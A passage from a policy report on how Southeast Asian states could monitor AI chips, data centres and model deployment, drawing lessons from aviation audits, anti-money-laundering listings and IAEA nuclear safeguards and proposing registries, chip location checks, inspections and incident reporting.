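*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman, tested how firms behave instead. Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries and asked for help setting up companies with untraceable owners. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. But firms in tax havens, which had faced blacklists for years, followed the international rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which had not. Pressure on governments seems able to change how private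 firms behave, but the study compares places with different histories, so it cannot show that the blacklists caused the difference.

Both of the region's cases also suggest that the effect can fade, since FATF removed the Philippines and Vietnam from its list and later put them back. But the test had become harder in between. Since 2013 FATF has judged both whether the laws exist and whether the system works, so a state could fail the second time without having got worse.

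### Nuclear material: two sets of books

Nuclear safeguards depend on the host state even more than aviation rules do, but they give inspectors physical material to check. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must keep accounts of their nuclear material and report them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare these accounts with the operator's records, count or measure the material on site, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

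Suppose a facility starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20, ships out 15, and measures 104.6 kilograms at the end:

100 + 20 − 15 − 104.6 = 0.4 kilograms unaccounted for

The inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain a discrepancy of 0.4 kilograms. They can also judge how serious a discrepancy is, because the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

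The IAEA can also check uranium shipments, because the exporting and receiving states both report the transfer and the agency matches the two reports. No body collects both export and import reports for Nvidia's chips, so a Malaysian minister had to ask Washington who was importing them.

The five states have coped with this system, but their task has been small. None of them runs a nuclear power plant, and together they have a handful of research reactors. Foreign governments also made the task easier by paying to remove highly enriched uranium, the most dangerous fuel. The last of it left Vietnam in 2013, and by 2016 there was none in Southeast Asia. A good record on a few reactors is therefore weak evidence that these states could oversee 117 data centre projects.

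Nuclear material accounts also miss material that a state never declares. Iraq had declared nuclear material and admitted inspectors, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more activities and gives inspectors wider access. It has been in force in Indonesia since 1999, the Philippines since 2010, Vietnam since 2012 and Thailand since 2017. Malaysia signed it in 2005 but had not brought it into force by 2024.

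By then, a failure had occurred in Malaysia that the nuclear accounts could not have caught. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A company near Kuala Lumpur had made them for the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. No uranium was involved, so nothing was missing from those accounts, and Malaysia had no general law controlling exports of such parts.

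Malaysia passed its export control law, the Strategic Trade Act, in April 2010, days before its prime minister met President Obama in Washington. The Act took six and a half years and some American pressure to write, but it was already in place when Malaysia needed to control AI chips, and Malaysia now applies it to them.

### What AI has of all this

| What helped | Aviation | Money laundering | Nuclear material | AI in late 2026 |
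|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who check the national authority | ICAO, American and European assessors | Officials from other states | IAEA inspectors | None |
| A cost for failing | Lost routes | Wary banks, less foreign capital | Loss of nuclear trade, referral to the Security Council | Loss of American chips; nothing for deployment or incidents |
| Something to count | Aircraft, licences, airports | Reports and prosecutions, but not the laundered money | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, but not copies of a model |
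| Help with the work | ICAO and foreign regulators | Regional group of states | IAEA training, paid removal of fuel | Guidance and some training, with no standard to train for |
| Local firms that want to pass | Airlines, hotels | Large banks | A few reactor operators | Data centre operators |

Compute controls resemble the regimes that worked, since Malaysia's data centre companies want to keep their chip suppliers much as airlines want to keep their routes. But they lack an independent auditor. The US government judges Malaysia by its own unpublished standard and gives the trade ministry no score it could work to improve.

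AI deployment looks more like money laundering, because officials cannot count what they are looking for and the people doing it have reasons to hide. A weak FATF record makes foreign banks wary, but if Indonesia never checked which chatbots its people used, other states would have nothing unsafe to refuse at their borders and no Indonesian company would lose a customer. Any harm to other countries would come too late to serve as a warning.

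Incident reporting is closer to aviation in one respect, because ICAO audits a state's ability to investigate accidents. But two extra overdoses a year at a hospital are easier to miss than a plane crash, so an auditor of incident reporting would need to test whether the state finds incidents itself as well as whether it investigates those reported to it.

### Unable or unwilling?

Since the 1990s, political scientists have debated why states break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), the law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly intend to keep the agreements they sign. They attributed most failures to unclear treaties, governments' lack of means to comply, or the time that change takes. They recommended reporting, discussion and technical help, and thought sanctions were costly and rarely useful.

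George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties, but argued that they do so because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. When a treaty requires a real change, they argued, states gain by cheating, and only a penalty that outweighs the gain will make them comply.

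If capacity is the problem, states should improve when they get help, whether or not anyone threatens them, but if incentives are the problem, they should improve after a threat and make less effort once it has gone.

The start of reform fits the argument of Downs and colleagues better. Help had been available earlier, but Thailand created its new aviation regulator within months of the red flag, the Philippine Congress passed its 2001 anti-money-laundering act under a deadline, and Vietnam adopted its new plan a week after FATF's statement. Thailand was slow to regain an American rating that none of its airlines urgently needed, and Vietnam has been slow to get off FATF's list, which has done little visible damage to its economy.

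The time reform took fits Chayes and Chayes better. Indonesia's airlines were barred from Europe, a heavy penalty, yet most of them waited almost eleven years for the ban to be lifted. Some people in Jakarta probably wanted to fix the problem sooner. Qualified staff had the lowest or second-lowest score in every set of Asia-Pacific averages from 2017 to 2026, because inspectors take years to train and airlines pay them more than regulators do. Malaysia, which has the highest income of the five, recovered its American rating fastest, in under three years, even though its airlines had few flights to the United States to protect.

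These cases suggest that whether a government starts to reform depends on a penalty, while its staff and money determine how soon it finishes. Four recoveries are too few to measure either effect, and governments that wanted to improve may have found it useful to blame foreigners for the cost. But none of the cases shows a large improvement from training alone, and training is roughly all the five states can expect on AI at present. No penalty produced a working regulator in much less than three years.

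Vietnam will soon provide another test. If FATF escalates in 2027 and prosecutions rise within months, the government already had the means to prosecute but lacked a reason to. If Vietnam changes more laws and prosecutions still don't rise, it probably has too few police units and courts able to handle these cases, and moving it to a harsher list would not add more.

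## Which monitoring duties to give to whom

Because weak regulators take years to improve, an AI agreement drafted in 2027 would have to work before most of the regulators it relies on are ready. Its drafters could split the three monitoring duties into smaller tasks and give each task to whoever could do it soonest. For each task they would need to ask four questions:

1. Who already holds the information? A duty costs least when it falls on someone who keeps the record anyway.
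2. Who can compel its disclosure? This is usually the government of the country where the holder has its office and assets.
3. Who can check it? A checker needs something that the reporting party does not control, such as a second set of records or access to the building.
4. Who bears the cost of silence? A company that suffers from its own silence has a reason to speak up. If the harm falls on strangers, the agreement has to supply the reason.

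| Task | Holds the information | Can compel disclosure | Can check | Bears the cost of silence | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold into a country | Chip and server makers | Seller's home state | Host state's customs | Other states | Seller's home state |
| Chips in a building | Data centre operator | Host state | Inspectors on site | Other states | Host state |
| Who rents the chips | Cloud company | Host state; seller's home state, through export licences | Auditors | Other states | Cloud company |
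| New versions of a model | Developer | Developer's home state | Testing institutes | Users everywhere | Developer |
| AI in banks and hospitals | Bank or hospital | Host state | Sector regulators | Customers and patients | Host state |
| Harm to a patient | Hospital; developer, for the logs | Host state; developer's home state | Health regulators | Patients, some of them abroad | Both states |

No company or hospital that holds the information suffers all the harm caused by withholding it, so every monitoring task needs a check or a penalty, whoever does the reporting.

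Home states, where the developers and chip makers are based, also have limits. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe BIS, the American export control agency, as short of money and working with outdated technology, so they look for checks that private companies could carry out alongside it. Their paper is the most detailed recent guide to tracking chips, and they suggest that the same methods could later serve an international AI agreement. But they give the work to BIS, exporters or accredited auditors, and leave out the government of the country where the chips are.

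### A 100-megawatt data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a 100-megawatt data centre in Johor and leases it to a cloud company from Singapore, which installs Nvidia chips and rents them to customers in several countries. This would not be an unusually large project. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), or an average of about 200 megawatts each.

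Nvidia rates its DGX H100 server, which holds eight H100 chips, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. Cooling and other equipment need power too, so assume that the site draws 1.3 kilowatts for every kilowatt that reaches the servers:

100,000 ÷ 1.3 = about 77,000 kilowatts for servers

77,000 ÷ 10.2 × 8 = about 60,000 chips

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips need about 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72, so the same site could hold about 46,000 of them. The power figure gives only the maximum number of chips, since the building may be partly empty, but it can show that a declaration is wrong. If the tenant declares 10,000 H100s and the servers draw 77 megawatts, an inspector should ask what else is running.

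A customer would need only about 760 of the 60,000 chips, or 1.3%, to reach the threshold in the American rule on remote access. Counting chips would therefore say little about who was using them. An inspector would need eight kinds of record:

| Record | Who has it | Can Malaysia get it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers delivered to the site | Nvidia, server makers and resellers | No; needs an agreement with the seller's home state |
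| Import declaration that identifies AI chips | Customs has declarations for computers in general | Partly; needs a new customs category |
| Inventory of chips on site, with their owners | Operator and tenant | Only if they volunteer it; needs new law |
| Name of the tenant | Operator; apparently the investment agency, MIDA | Partly; needs a duty to report changes |
| Customers who rent the chips, and how many each uses | Tenant | No; needs new law |
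| Power use | Operator and electricity company | Probably; needs an arrangement to share it |
| Chips removed for repair, sale or scrapping | Operator and tenant | No; needs new law |
| Export permits | Trade ministry | Yes, since July 2025 |

MIDA seems to keep some record of tenants. Tan reports that the trade ministry relied on MIDA's records in November when it stated that PT Megaspeed International was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia.

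The government may fill some of the other gaps. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described a possible law under which applicants would disclose a data centre's operator, its location and the number of AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His list did not include customers or the chips' serial numbers. He spoke of companies planning to build, and if the law covered only those, it would miss the 55 data centres already in operation.

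With a complete inventory, the inspection itself would be manageable. If 600 of the 60,000 chips had gone, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would very probably include at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = about 95%

Two officials spending ten minutes on each chip could finish in about three days. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the officials also check that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. They should confirm their guides' identities too, because in the American case about replica servers, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

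### Matching sales with imports

Malaysia asked Washington for a list of chip importers because it had no delivery records of its own. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes monitoring that starts earlier in the supply chain, with chip factories registering with a central verifier.

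An agreement could combine these ideas with the method nuclear inspectors use for uranium. The seller's home state would report the serial numbers it had sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia would report those that importers had registered. An international office would match the two lists and tell both governments which numbers were missing, so neither would have to give its full list to the other.

Malaysia could collect its half through an import licence or a simple register. A licence would let officials stop a suspicious shipment before it arrived, but it would delay legitimate ones, and companies might bribe officials to grant it. A register, with a penalty for unregistered chips, is probably enough for a country that wants the investment. It would also need a new entry each time a chip changed hands or moved to another building.

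Paperwork alone would not stop a determined smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald rate export document checks as low in effectiveness because companies can forge documents and hide their owners. Nvidia's chips also pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers, so the first buyer may not be the final one. The register would therefore also need the location checks and visits described below.

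An American list would also leave out Chinese-made chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. If monitors counted only Nvidia's products, data centres would have a reason to buy Huawei's, so China would have to share sales records on the same terms.

### Checking customers

The Singaporean cloud company knows who rents its chips, or at least who pays for them. A US export rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, already requires buyers of certain chips to run "rigorous" customer checks and block unauthorised remote access. An agreement could require the same of every large cloud company.

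Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of stronger customer checks as medium. Checks at the time of purchase can reveal hidden owners, but they don't show what happens afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald therefore add audits of the computing capacity that a cloud company provides to each customer. No export control agency uses this method yet.

A cloud company would have a conflict of interest in investigating its own customers. To reduce the conflict, the host state could choose the auditor and charge the cloud company for the work. The agreement could also limit the duty to large customers. If the cloud company had to report only customers renting 760 H100s or more, the 60,000 chips in Johor could serve at most about 80 of them at a time, few enough for two officials to read every file properly. A customer could split its order among several shell companies to stay below the threshold,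 so the auditor would need to look for shared owners and payment accounts.

### Checking where the chips are

Modern AI chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how an outside regulator could use this to locate them. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that arrives within one millisecond must therefore have come from less than 100 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor:

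2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Johor within one millisecond. An operator can reroute traffic to lengthen the delay, but this would only make the chip look farther away. The greater risks are a stolen key and a server that a smuggler controls.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too imprecise to distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, across a narrow strait, but easily precise enough to distinguish Johor from China. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of the servers needed for this. The upper figure is about the value of the 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized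 in June.

The companies are moving in this direction. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its location-checking software, but gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers about 100,000 chips, which is fewer chips than two sites like the one in Johor would hold. Nvidia will also send its own inspectors, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

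Congress may make such checks compulsory. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). They include the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a congressman that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

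Location checks have two large gaps. They don't work on chips in a box or a warehouse, so the only sign of a diversion before installation would be a delivery that never came online. They also can't replace customer checks, because a chip in Johor would correctly register as being there even if a company in Shanghai were renting it remotely.

### Joint inspections

Malaysian officials can legally enter a building in Malaysia if parliament authorizes it, and foreign inspectors have less reason to protect a Malaysian investor, so a joint team would have both advantages. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but costly and intrusive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports and anomalies found by cheaper checks.

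An agreement should let the inspectors choose the date of each visit and give the operator a day's notice at most. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, so a company might know when to expect one and move equipment beforehand.

Stricter proposals would put inspectors or their equipment on site permanently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras, aimed at the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require continuous verification of how declared clusters use their chips. If the international body could not tell whether a use was allowed, the operator would have to switch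 the chips off. That may be justified if the aim is to stop a dangerous training run. But a Malaysian government that has staked so much on data centre investment would be hard to persuade, and five such governments would be unlikely to accept it before the United States and China did.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a less laborious alternative, in which an authority requests particular chips by serial number and the owner must send them in within a day or two. They argue that this would add little to the normal work of replacing faulty chips, because one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, the Johor site would replace about 270 a year, so requesting the 300 chips needed for a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss would roughly double the work. Requesting 29 would add only a little, and would give the same chance of detecting a 10% loss.

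Under one proposal, owners would send the chips to an American embassy or consulate. Malaysian customs could receive them instead, with an international inspector present. This would be easier to defend in Kuala Lumpur and would give customs officers practice in recognising the chips.

### Models and incidents

The developer is the first to know when it deploys a new model version, and its home state can fine it for not reporting this. The agreement could require the developer to notify every participating government when it replaces a model and to include the test results. The five states would keep the monitoring they can do through banks and hospitals, which already answer to local regulators.

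A regional testing centre could check the developer's results. Five countries could share its biologists and model testers instead of each hiring their own, and it could test in Thai, Vietnamese, Malay, Indonesian and Filipino, which a laboratory in London or San Francisco might neglect. Singapore's media regulator ran a smaller exercise of this kind in late 2024, when people from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, tried to provoke biased answers from chatbots in English and in their own languages. The new ASEAN AI Safety Network could organise such work every year.

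A centre under ASEAN would have no power over a Californian company. Because ASEAN decides by consensus, a government could also block a report that embarrassed its national AI champion. The centre's founding text should therefore let its director publish results without a vote, and national regulators should decide what to do about them. Singapore would be the natural host because it already has a testing institute, but its neighbours might reasonably want some of the posts and a say in which tests are run.

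Monitoring incidents takes two governments. The hospital in Cebu can report what happened to its patients, but the developer's home state has to obtain the logs. Some of the legal basis exists. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on makers of the most capable models. Neither gives the Philippine government a right to see the reports. An agreement could create one, for example by giving the home state 14 days to answer a request for logs about a named product and date.

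The hospital also needs a reason to report. Aviation regulators commonly protect people who report their own honest mistakes. A health ministry could do the same by promising not to fine a hospital for an error it reports promptly, though patients should keep their right to compensation.

### Paying regulators for results

The five states will need money for this work. *Cash on Delivery* (2010), by the economists Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff, proposed that donors pay a government a fixed sum for each unit of progress an independent auditor confirms, and let the government decide how to make that progress.

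Which result a regulator is paid for matters more than how much it is paid. A regulator paid for each fine would look for shops with missing certificates. A better measure is the share of planted errors that the regulator finds. Auditors could arrange with willing data centres to put 50 false entries in their chip inventories, and pay the regulator $20,000 for each one it caught. A regulator that found 40 would earn $800,000.

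The weakest regulator would then receive the least money, although it needs the most. Donors could pay a basic grant for salaries first and add the results payment after two or three years. They should also keep the timing of the test secret, or the regulator may check carefully for only one month a year.

### Reports nobody reads and powers used against critics

Too much reporting could overwhelm a small authority. If the monitoring system checked the 60,000 chips in Johor once a day and one check in 1,000 failed because of a network fault, a single building would produce 60 false alarms a day. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that existing location schemes only produce a report and leave the response to an exporter, regulator or inspector. It proposes hardware that can act on a chip that is in the wrong place.

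A remote switch would solve the staffing problem but create a worse political one, since whoever held it could turn off another country's data centres. Reducing the number of alerts would be safer. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about five chips a week would stop responding for ordinary reasons. The system could therefore alert an official only if, say, 50 chips stopped responding in a week. The authority should also publish how many alerts it received and how many it investigated, so that an international body would notice if nobody was following them up.

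Reporting duties can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Chatbot logs could show a government who had asked about a protest, whereas chip serial numbers would be of little use for silencing journalists. The agreement could therefore give host states broad powers over chips and much narrower ones over chatbots. A regulator would receive model versions, test results and totals. To see an individual conversation, it would need a court order that named the incident, and the developer's home state could refuse a request that looked political. These limits would slow some honest investigations in Vietnam and the Philippines, but the delay is worth accepting given how governments in the region have used blocking powers.

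### Objections from the region

Some Southeast Asian officials and commentators see chip monitoring as serving a rivalry between other countries. The Eco-Business opinion article *The US-China AI chip war* describes the region's dilemmas over whether to align its technology with one great power and how to prevent illegal diversion of restricted chips. An agreement could separate these dilemmas by covering every large cluster, regardless of who made or rented the chips. Malaysia would be right to refuse a treaty that merely repeated the American rule.

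Cost is a more immediate objection. Bankers told Teoh in November that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled until Washington clarified its rules. A former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Both estimates come from people in the industry, who have an interest in looser rules. But a safety regime would also drive away some customers, probably those who least wanted inspectors to know who they were. A published register could win some lenders back, because a bank could check a borrower's tenants before lending. Richer states should still pay for the inspections, since they would share the benefit.

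Eco-Business' *For Southeast Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* argues that AI should remain affordable, locally relevant and continuously available to the region. If a regime cut off a whole country's chips because its regulator failed a customs audit, hospitals and schools would lose computing power. Penalties should therefore fall first on the data centre or cloud company that broke the rule. A ban on new shipments to the country would come later, after published warnings and a chance to fix the problem. The regime should keep that ban available because aviation shows that a broad penalty gets attention.

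Johari said that if Speedmatrix bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate. Malaysian officials need a Malaysian statute before they can enforce an agreement. The agreement should therefore include model clauses on inventories, tenants and inspections, and its duties should start only once a state has had time to pass them into law. Until then, the seller's home state would do more of the work.

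The hardest objection to answer is that the region had no part in writing the rules. The US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that two days after BIS filed it, Johari said Malaysian data centres should comply. A government in that position may cooperate while its companies need chips and stop when they can get them elsewhere.

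The five governments will soon have two chances to change this. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and the UN's consultations before the May meeting in New York are open to all five. In its comments to BIS, Malaysia could ask the agency to tell the host state about every chip licence it grants for a site there. Washington would lose little by agreeing, and Malaysia's inspectors would have a delivery figure to check.
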